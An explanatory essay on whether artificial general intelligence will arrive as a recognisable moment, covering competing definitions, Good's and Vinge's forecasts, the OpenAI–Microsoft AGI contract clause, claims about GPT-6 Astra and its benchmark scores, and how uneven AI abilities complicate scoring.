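# Will there be an "AGI moment"? How to judge whether, and when, AI crossed the threshold

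## What an "AGI moment" would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental work. There is no agreed test for it, and definitions differ considerably in what they require. For decades, many people who thought about AGI expected it to arrive on a particular day or in a particular month, after which everyone would know that machines had caught up with people.

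Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, once predicted that AGI would arrive in one big moment. While presenting GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he told reporters that AGI had instead come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He personally thought the model met the bar, and he still expected people looking back in a couple of years to put the creation of AGI at "about this time" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

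Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had gone further two years earlier, at the company's 2024 developer conference. Kevin Weil, then its chief product officer, described to him the old idea that people would go to sleep one day without AGI and wake up the next day with it. Altman replied that things would feel blurry for a while, that progress was a smooth exponential, and that most people looking back probably would not agree on when the milestone was reached, according to a transcript published by the podcast Latent Space. Brockman, by contrast, thinks people will be able to date AGI in hindsight, even though the date wasn't clear at the time.

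### Three claims in one phrase

Weil's picture of the sleeper combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that AI passes from clearly below a stated threshold to clearly above it within a short, datable period (a "fast crossing"). The second is that the rate of progress changes sharply, so that the years after the event look unlike the years before. The third is that people recognise the event while it is happening.

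A made-up score shows how AI could cross a threshold without any noticeable change. Suppose that one number captures AI ability, that it starts at 1 and doubles every year, and that the threshold for AGI is 100. The score is 64 after six years and 128 after seven, so it passes 100 after about 6.6 years (the base-2 logarithm of 100). Someone who could measure the score perfectly could name the day, but the score would keep growing at the same rate, and a person who used the system the week before and the week after would notice no difference. Steady growth eventually crosses any fixed threshold, and the date depends on which threshold people choose.

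How long even the fast crossing takes depends on how closely judges agree about where the line is. If they agree that 90 is clearly below AGI and 110 clearly above it, the crossing takes about three and a half months. If the definition is so loose that reasonable judges disagree about everything between 50 and 200, it takes two years on the same curve. Part of the disagreement over whether there was a "moment" may stem from the width of this grey zone. Altman described something similar in 2024. OpenAI's staff used to ask of each finished system in what way it was not an AGI, and the answer was easy when the system was a robotic hand that solved a puzzle cube or a program that played a video game. By the time he spoke, the question had become harder to answer, and he took the new importance of definitions as a sign that AGI was close. That inference is weaker than it seems, because definitions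 would matter just as much if the grey zone were very wide and its far edge still years away.

The pace of progress can also change without a crossing. If the doubling time in the example drops from twelve months to six when the score is only 8, the threshold of 100 is still almost two years away. Observers may well miss the change at first, since one or two high readings could be luck. People can also recognize a crossing that is slow and involves no change of pace. If the score doubles only once in ten years and everybody accepts the test, the passage from 50 to 200 takes twenty years. The public can follow it the whole way and agree that it is happening without being able to point to the day it happened.

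Altman has at times held a view that fits the first case almost exactly. Okemwa reports in *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in technological breakthroughs* that Altman had earlier suggested AGI would pass quickly, with surprisingly little effect on society, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would still be a long way off at that point.

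Exponential growth misleads people who judge by feel. In the example, the gain over the coming year is always twice the gain over the past year, whether the score is 8 or 8,000. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that from anywhere on such a curve, the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat. A strong sense of being at a turning point is therefore no evidence that the pace has changed, because people would have had the same sense five years earlier.

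### The terms

The term "AGI" caught on around the turn of the century among researchers who objected that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this definition requires both breadth and autonomy. A system can have plenty of one and little of the other.

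AI systems improve unevenly, and can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. This pattern is called an uneven or "jagged" capability profile. Current systems, in Seth's example, are very good at coding and mathematical proofs but much less good at commonsense reasoning. Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1988, is that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and vice versa. Because each skill passes the human level at its own time, a broad threshold has no single crossing date until somebody decides how to weigh the skills against each other.

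Autonomous AI research means AI systems choosing, running and interpreting the research that improves AI, without people doing any essential part. AI can be very useful to researchers without meeting this definition. For example, *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which earlier models played a major role in supervising the training. AI could supervise training well while people still decided what to build and what the results meant. The research threshold is the point at which AI can do autonomous AI research or speeds up AI research by a stated factor, depending on the judge's definition.

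Recursive self-improvement is a loop that might follow AGI, in which better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people, and "fast" or "slow" describes how long it takes. Some press reports use "singularity", an older word for a point past which people can no longer predict or control the technology, as another name for AGI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a persistent critic of claims about AI, objects in Live Science that the word usually means a step beyond AGI.

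### Why the research threshold gets special attention

Most thresholds are like the line at 100 in the example. An AI that drafts contracts as well as a good lawyer may change law firms a great deal, but it does not bring the next AI any sooner, except perhaps by earning money for its developer. AI research is different because its product is AI. Once machines do the work that sets the pace of progress, the pace depends on how good the machines are, so the doubling time in the example could change. Crossing this threshold could therefore alter the timing of everything that comes later.

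In the same 2024 exchange in which he dismissed the idea of an AGI moment, Altman said that an AI system materially better than all of OpenAI at AI research felt like "some sort of important discontinuity". He then qualified this, saying that it was probably still wrong to think about it that way and that the curve was probably still smooth.

There are grounds for that hesitation, because help with research also arrives gradually. Jon Crowcroft, professor of communications systems at the University of Cambridge, accepts that AI is slowly doing more of the work of improving AI. But he told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as compilers (programs that translate code into a form machines can run). Compilers made programmers faster, and programmers used some of the time they saved to write better compilers, but no explosion followed.

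A believer in the research threshold can reply that compilers never removed the need for people. Programmers still had to decide what to write, so human attention limited the whole process, however good the tools became. The disagreement is then about whether automating the final human task has an effect that automating all the earlier ones did not. That depends partly on how much improvements in AI speed up further research, and calling a system "AGI" does little to settle it. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that the part earlier models played in training Astra, if it grows and accelerates, is arguably far more important than any declaration of AGI.

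### Good and Vinge

The expectation of a sudden event owes much to a short argument in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated 1965). Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century.

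Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, notes in his study of the argument that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably". Good's definition requires the machine to beat everyone at everything, but the explosion needs only one skill, designing machines. If a machine's abilities are uneven, that skill could pass the human level well before or well after the others, so the research threshold and AGI may come years apart. Good's paragraph describes the outcome, human intelligence left far behind, but gives no sign by which an observer could tell that the explosion had begun.

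Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, took up that question in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected to see signs beforehand. A shrinking elite would do the truly productive work, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. Ideas would spread ever faster, and even the most radical would soon be commonplace. The singularity itself would probably arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution, and the event that triggered it would likely surprise even the researchers involved, whom Vinge imagined protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic.

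Vinge expected such speed by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can do so faster because they can represent the world in their heads. He argued that minds greater than human ones would speed up progress again, and might create even more intelligent successors in even less time. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* quotes his forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and his remark that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the wider window is still open.

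Vinge thus expected both a fast crossing and a sharp change of pace. But his essay gives less reason to think people would recognize the crossing than its reputation suggests, because the symptoms he listed build up slowly and could have other causes, and the trigger comes without warning even to the people best placed to see it.

### What hangs on the answer

The practical question is whether legislators, companies and AI laboratories can write rules that take effect when AGI arrives, and wait until then. The risk of waiting depends on how much the pace of progress changes at the threshold. Suppose judges need six months to agree that AI has crossed it (the recognition lag). If the imaginary score keeps doubling once a year, it will be about 1.4 times the threshold when they agree. If the crossing cuts the doubling time to one month, it will be 64 times the threshold. Waiting makes sense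 for someone who thinks the crossing will be obvious immediately, or that a late response will do little harm. Anyone who expects a sudden acceleration and slow agreement among judges should want rules that take effect earlier.

One important contract, between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, did use AGI as a trigger. While that clause was in force, a declaration of AGI would have had to satisfy Microsoft, which had money at stake. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes. Siegler himself concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

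Legislators face the same difficulty and have less room to renegotiate. Some official strategies and policies already refer to AGI, and Mitchell warned in Scientific American that differing definitions could change how governments apply those documents. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told the magazine that a regulation that fits every definition was "simply impossible".

Safety measures can depend on a narrower threshold than AGI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "critical" cybersecurity threshold for models that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing once it judged that the model could reach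 that level, and later restricted the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. None of this required a decision about whether Astra was AGI, and OpenAI took the first precautions before it had confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. The process still depends on OpenAI, which both wrote the threshold and judged whether its own model had reached it.

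## Choosing the event to be dated

OpenAI could act on its cybersecurity threshold before it released Astra because it had written the threshold down. It has also written down what AGI means, but in more than one way. Its charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, while elsewhere the company speaks of AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, lists both alongside several rival definitions. Google DeepMind's definition requires AI to be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, requires a system that can efficiently learn skills outside its training data. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, years may pass between its meeting one definition and the next. Toner points out that such differences once seemed harmless, since an AI that climbed smoothly from the level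 of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports two views that put the arrival of AGI years apart. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that it arrived with the first large language models, which could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early champion of the term AGI, thinks today's systems still don't qualify, because a truly intelligent machine would not have to take in the whole internet first. The two men could disagree about the date even if they agreed about everything these systems can do.

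### What a date requires

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes five questions to ask of any definition of AGI:

- Can people turn it into a test whose result competent judges would accept?
- Does it require breadth, across fields that its supporters cannot trim after seeing the results?
- Does it state whether the system has to act on its own?
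- Does it name the standard of comparison, such as which people and at what tasks?
- Will the same rule give a comparable answer in later years?

Each answer gets a low, partial or high mark, and the marks are not added up. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it.

OpenAI's charter gets a partial mark on all five questions. The bare claim that AI beats people at many tasks does worst, with a partial mark for testability and low marks for everything else. None of the definitions scores high on stability over time, which matters because people can move the date of AGI if they can reinterpret the definition. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the rules and gave the marks, and says that independent scorers still need to try the method. But the marks do not go out of date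 with each new model, because they concern the wording of the definitions.

Some of the five questions also matter more than others for dating the event. Breadth determines whether an event deserves the name AGI, but a narrow event can still have a clear date. Leaving out autonomy is a bigger problem, because a system that performs well when prompted may arrive years before one that people can leave alone with a job, and a definition that doesn't distinguish between them fits both dates.

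The right definition also depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones looks for a rule that can support a public verdict. Someone who wants a trigger for safety precautions should accept some false alarms to get an early warning, and so might choose a lower threshold.

### Five candidates

The charter describes something that people care about, but its "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on labor markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. It also depends on AI itself, because when machines do a task cheaply, its price falls and the tasks left to people make up a larger share of what the economy values. A system could therefore take over one task after another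 without ever reaching "most". Some forecasters avoid this by using a fixed list of jobs. Aguilera Briones cites a threshold of automating more than 90 percent of the economic roles of 2025, where a role counts as soon as AI could fill it, even if no employer has made the switch. But it is hard to show that AI could do a job that nobody has given it.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a grid of depth (how well a system performs compared with skilled people) and breadth (how many kinds of task it can handle). Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" AGI matches the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and judging its own work. An "expert" AGI matches the 90th percentile. The framework could give each level its own date, which suits gradual progress better than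 a single threshold does. It rates the language models of the time as "emerging", the lowest level. It describes what a good set of tests would need but does not supply one, so two laboratories could build different sets in good faith and date competent AGI to different years.

A cognitive test battery does fix the list of tests. In 2025, 33 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, took ten broad abilities from a well-established psychological model of human intelligence and defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult on all ten. GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and AGI would arrive on the day a system scored 100 percent. This is about as easy to date as a broad definition gets. It is somewhat unclear what the date would mean, because a memory test may not measure the same thing in a person as in a machine that can keep notes. Todd also suspects that a system could score 100 percent and still lack abilities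 that are hard to test.

Accountants could audit a profit figure, but profits depend partly on prices, competitors and the cost of electricity. Two companies with equally capable systems could reach the same figure years apart, and a company that gave its system away would never reach it. A narrow product could also earn enough to reach the figure.

The research threshold is narrow by definition, since it covers only AI research. AI Futures, a forecasting group, divides it into steps, including an "automated coder" that could replace an AI project's whole programming staff and, later, a "superhuman AI researcher" that could automate all of the research. Todd suggests that AI has automated the research when progress would slow more if a laboratory stopped using AI than if it fired all its human researchers. This is a clear causal question, but no laboratory is going to run the experiment.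 Judges would have to estimate the answer from records that the companies hold, even where a company such as Anthropic has set itself a research threshold. Insiders would probably know the date well before anyone else.

### Does "human-level" name anything?

Three of the five candidates compare AI with people. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" does not name a single property, because people differ in ability, education and the tools they use, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up the results. People are also not general in any formal sense, because they are good at what their surroundings have prepared them for and very bad at other tasks, such as very large sums. Majumdar therefore writes the claim as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*), meaning that system *A* is an AGI relative to a family of tasks *T*, a distribution *μ* that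 determines how often each task comes up, a measure of performance *Π* and a budget *B* of computing power, memory, time and tools. Majumdar considers a claim that leaves these out to be undefined rather than false.

A hypothetical example shows how much the distribution of tasks matters. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on short tasks and 0.40 on projects that last for weeks, while a skilled person scores 0.70 on both. If four in five tasks are short, the system averages 0.84 and beats the person. If half are short, it averages 0.675 and loses. The system wins only if short tasks make up more than about 55 percent of the total, and neither its abilities nor the person's determine how many of the tasks are short.

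The argument works against the bare phrase "human-level," but if the system's score on long projects rises above 0.70, the system beats the person under every possible weighting. "Human-level" then marks out a period that begins when some reasonable weighting puts the system ahead and ends when all of them do. Judges who can't agree on weights could still agree on those two dates, as long as they fix which people the system is compared with and under what conditions. The conditions matter because, as one of Todd's readers notes, an expert with a pencil is far better at mathematics than one without, and better again with mathematical software.

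Majumdar's point about the limits of human ability is weaker, because a standard of comparison need not be universal. Horses differ in strength and can't do everything an engine can, yet engineers made horsepower a usable unit by agreeing on a number. The test battery does something similar by specifying a well-educated adult as its standard.

Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can undo a system's AGI status. If that status depends on an average score between 0 and 1, moving 1 percent of the weight between tasks changes the score by at most 0.01, so only a system close to the threshold could lose its status. Strict definitions are more fragile. If a definition allows failure on just one task in a hundred, moving slightly more than 1 percent of the weight onto tasks the system fails will always disqualify it.

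### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a practical reason to care about the wording. When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI said that it intended to license "pre-AGI technologies" (Simon Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). VentureBeat later reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI as its charter defined it, and that Microsoft's licenses would not cover any system that qualified.

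That arrangement defined AGI and named a judge, but the judge belonged to one of the parties. Declaring AGI could have freed OpenAI from obligations to its largest investor, Microsoft, which worried that a declaration might come too early, according to Fortune (2025).

The two companies' unpublished 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold for AGI. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to these documents, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, since AGI could not arrive under the contract before OpenAI's technology was capable of paying those investors in full. The test was less exact than the figure suggests, because the reported wording concerns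 the ability to generate profits, which somebody would have had to forecast.

In October 2025 the companies changed the judge. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that it made. Several things depended on the panel:

- OpenAI would go on sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the share at roughly 20 percent.
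- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 in any case, and now included models built after AGI.

Microsoft (2025) published the revenue-sharing term in the same words. The panel removed OpenAI's power to decide alone, and the last provision reduced what Microsoft could lose. But the companies did not say how the panel would work, and Transformer noted that it was unclear which definition the experts would use. OpenAI would still have gained if the panel confirmed AGI early, and Microsoft if it did so late, so the panel would have had to resolve any vagueness in the definition.

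On February 27, 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process remained the same. An amendment on April 27 ended the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments, which now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The published terms don't mention AGI. Willison read them as the end of the clause, and Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer had a contractual trigger supports this reading.

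OpenAI said the amendment would make the agreement simpler and more predictable. Two well-advised companies with billions of dollars at stake had tried using a board, a profit figure and a panel of experts to determine whether AGI had been reached, then settled on calendar dates, which neither side could dispute. Their experience is relevant to anyone planning a law or another contract that depends on the word AGI.

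### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released Astra a little over four months after the amendment, when money no longer depended on the word "AGI". Brockman, who personally thought Astra met the bar, also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing, according to a report Siegler quotes. On September 7 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that AGI had arrived with Astra. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men stand to gain if people believe them. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a good reason to ask what test they used. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

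The society, which is linked to a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. It reports lower scores on practical work, with 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The society found evidence for several proposed components of general intelligence, but no direct tests of Astra for others. For the imitation game, it found only results from earlier GPT models. It also said there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

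The society also gave a warning about which system people are judging. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model generated the proof and that Astra helped formalize and verify it. An observer who credits Astra with the proof is dating the arrival of a nonexistent system that combines the abilities of both models.

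#### One model, two scores

Brockman emphasized Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without written instructions and has to infer the goal for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured the same model with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 percent with a "provider adapter", which preserves the state of the OpenAI model's reasoning between requests. This probably helps because a system in a strange environment has to form guesses about how things work and refine them. Without its earlier reasoning, it has to reconstruct those guesses from whatever record it still has.

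The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher score is arguably the better measure of what Astra can do, since nobody asks the people in the comparison to forget their reasoning between moves. Astra would have met a 90 percent threshold under one harness and missed it under the other, so a judge setting that threshold would also have needed to specify the harness.

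Other tests show the same effect. The blog Tech Trenches reports that the security company Endor Labs ran Anthropic's Fable 5 model in two coding harnesses. In one, 59.8 percent of the solutions worked and 19 percent were secure. In the other, 72.6 percent worked and 29 percent were secure. So in practice, definitions of AGI apply to a model together with its harness, and a better harness can move a system across a threshold even if the model doesn't change.

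#### Objections and verdicts

ARC Prize said that Astra represented meaningful progress towards generalization, but that it was not claiming the model was AGI. Its ARC-AGI-3 test is meant to track progress towards systems that learn new skills efficiently, and a perfect score shows only that the test can no longer measure further progress. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers a very specific part of intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

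Walsh is probably right about the eight-year-old, but his objection only applies to a strict definition of AGI. He was asking whether Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities, and a single failure shows that it had not. The charter's definition requires a system to outperform people only at "most" paid work, and a system could do that while failing at many tasks that children can manage.

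Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had already proposed. It consisted of ten very different tasks, and they said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The choice of tasks is open to dispute, but Marcus and Brundage published their pass mark before Astra existed. Neither Brockman nor Huang offered a pass mark, even after Astra existed.

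The verdict on Astra therefore depends on the definition:

| Definition | What would settle it | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Evidence that AI outperforms people at most paid work | Undecided; the launch scores come from set tasks, not from whole jobs |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | An agreed set of tasks, scored against skilled people | Undecided; the framework has no fixed set |
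| Ten-ability test battery | A score of 100 percent | Undecided; the scores that OpenAI highlighted come from other tests |
| About $100 billion in profits | A financial forecast that both companies accept | Undecided, and without effect since April 2026 |
| Research threshold, strict form | AI research in which people do no essential part | Not met on the public evidence; OpenAI credits earlier models with help in supervising Astra's training |
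| Efficient learning of new skills | Success in unfamiliar environments | Strong evidence in favor, but ARC Prize makes no claim of AGI |
| All human cognitive abilities | No task at which people still do better | Not met, if Walsh is right |
| Generality, as Agüera y Arcas sees it | Abilities that nobody trained for directly | Met, as it was by the first language models |

OpenAI could have offered better evidence that Astra meets its charter's definition of AGI. The company has its own test of economically valuable tasks, GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. But according to the blog Tech Trenches, neither the launch announcement nor the accompanying safety document included a GDPval score for Astra. The blog concedes that a high score would not have proved the point, since the test consists of single tasks and a job goes on for months.

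AI crossed the threshold years before Astra under the definition that Astra most clearly meets. A judge would arrive at September 3, 2026 only by choosing a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as the threshold and accepting the provider adapter. Brockman may still be proved right, but he would need a definition that he has not yet given.

### "Minimum viable AGI"

Other models had prompted such a claim before Astra did. In *AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, a programmer with 25 years in the AGI debate made it for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. Unlike Brockman and Huang, he stated his criteria. An AGI should be able to think, including in novel ways, plan, achieve goals, including intermediate ones it sets for itself, and "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He called AI just general enough to deserve the label "minimum viable AGI". He thought it was hard to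 dispute that the models met the first three criteria. On the fourth, he admitted that they couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed their harnesses more than the models.

He chose the criteria after seeing the systems that would pass them, based on what he thinks he would have said in 2018. He granted that the declaration could perhaps have come with earlier models, such as Opus 4 or GPT-5. The word "attempt" sets a low bar, because a system can attempt a task and do it badly. Readers objected that he was judging from programming, the models' best subject, and that he gave no examples. He replied that he had not been trying to make a rigorous argument and had written the post mostly because he was alarmed.

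Todd, writing before Astra, rejected claims of this kind. He argued that the models didn't meet the most prominent definitions of AGI because they were still worse than almost everyone at projects that take more than a couple of days and at learning from experience over longer periods. He also rejected the appeal to harnesses, saying that if nobody has built the right one yet, AGI doesn't exist yet. That is a fair reply to the sandwich argument, but it doesn't apply to Astra's 99.9 percent, because the adapter existed and ARC Prize ran the test with it.

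### Dropping the term

Toner thinks people should stop using the term "AGI", which she describes as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when an AI system could read zip codes or filter spam but not both, the cloud was far away and the term was useful for indicating a direction. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. Serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was still a decade or more away. Toner concludes that people plainly can't rely on recognizing AGI when they see it.

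She suggests that anyone who expects AI to change the world should name the milestone that will do it and explain why. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, denying that crossing any such general threshold would be an event that calls for action.

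Todd would also like more precise terms, but he sees a reason to draw a line at the human level. In his view, AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool, while AI that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce. He also worries that announcing AGI early makes it sound harmless, since people will see that little has changed.

Toner's milestones also need definitions. Someone has to decide which human contributions count as essential for "fully automated" and, again, which humans to use for "as adaptable as humans". But each milestone is much narrower than AGI and has a stated consequence, such as an intelligence explosion or massive job losses, that people can watch for. A judge who follows her advice may end up with several dates and no reason to call any one of them the arrival of AGI.

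## Scoring an uneven capability profile

Most definitions of AGI require breadth, so a judge has to turn results on very different tasks into a single verdict. Because AI's abilities are uneven, two judges who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether progress has been steady or sudden if they combine the scores differently.

### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, did much to popularize the word "jagged." In a field experiment, they randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief introduction to writing prompts. On tasks that involved developing a new product and bringing it to market, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more subtasks and worked about 25 percent faster, and graders rated their work about 32 percent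 higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

The consultants did worse with AI, however, on a brand strategy case that required them to combine data from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Those without AI got the right answer 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for those with GPT-4 and 60 percent for those who had also had the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and consultants tended to accept its wrong conclusion.

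The researchers pictured a frontier of AI ability that runs unevenly through a person's work. Two tasks that seem equally hard to the person may lie on opposite sides of it, and the person can't tell which is on which side. The numbers are now out of date, since a current model might well solve the brand case. They also measure consultants using AI rather than AI alone, and the losses come from a single case. But the experiment showed that people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what AI can do. An employer can safely assume that a brilliant lawyer will remember tomorrow what she heard today, but can't assume the same of an AI that passes the bar exam.

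Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study, applied the idea to AGI in April 2025. He suggested that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly be called "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison 2025). In his view, they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable in others that it often took a human expert to tell where they could be trusted. Mollick admitted that a calculator is also superhuman at some tasks and useless at others, but he thought the models differed because they could handle a wide range of intellectual work, including tasks they had not been specifically trained for. He left open whether they were also AGI without the qualifier "jagged".

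Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the same pattern in remarks quoted by R&D World. He said the best language models can solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with "some very dumb problems".

### Why AI is uneven

One explanation for the uneven profile is how developers train AI. Models do best where they have a lot of material to learn from, such as general knowledge and writing. They also do well where a computer can check the answer. A developer can have a model attempt millions of programming problems, run each program and reward the attempts that work. Developers can't easily do this with brand strategies, whose success becomes clear years later, if at all.

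Recent successes fit this explanation. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists some of the most impressive. AI has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, and written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. A machine can check nearly all of this work, at least in part.

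Ease of checking can't fully explain the uneven profile, though. A program can easily check whether someone has found the way out of a maze or worked out an unstated rule for sorting cards, yet GPT-5 scored zero on both skills in the tests described below. Developers presumably also have to want a skill enough to train for it, and programming is worth more to them than solving mazes. If so, many of the remaining weaknesses may disappear one at a time, as developers decide each is worth working on.

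AI may also look uneven partly because people measure it against themselves. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports. People would look just as uneven if their abilities were scored against a computer's.

The two explanations are compatible. Riemer and Peter's point explains why there is a mismatch at all, and the history of training helps explain where AI is strong and where it is weak. But the weaknesses matter whichever yardstick we choose. People designed most jobs around what people can do, so an AI needs the ordinary human abilities too, or some substitute for them, to take over a whole job.

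### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed attempt to score the whole profile, the ten-ability test battery described in the previous section. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analyzing how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. Each ability is worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage.

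| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around several fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
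| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is odd in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, copy and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

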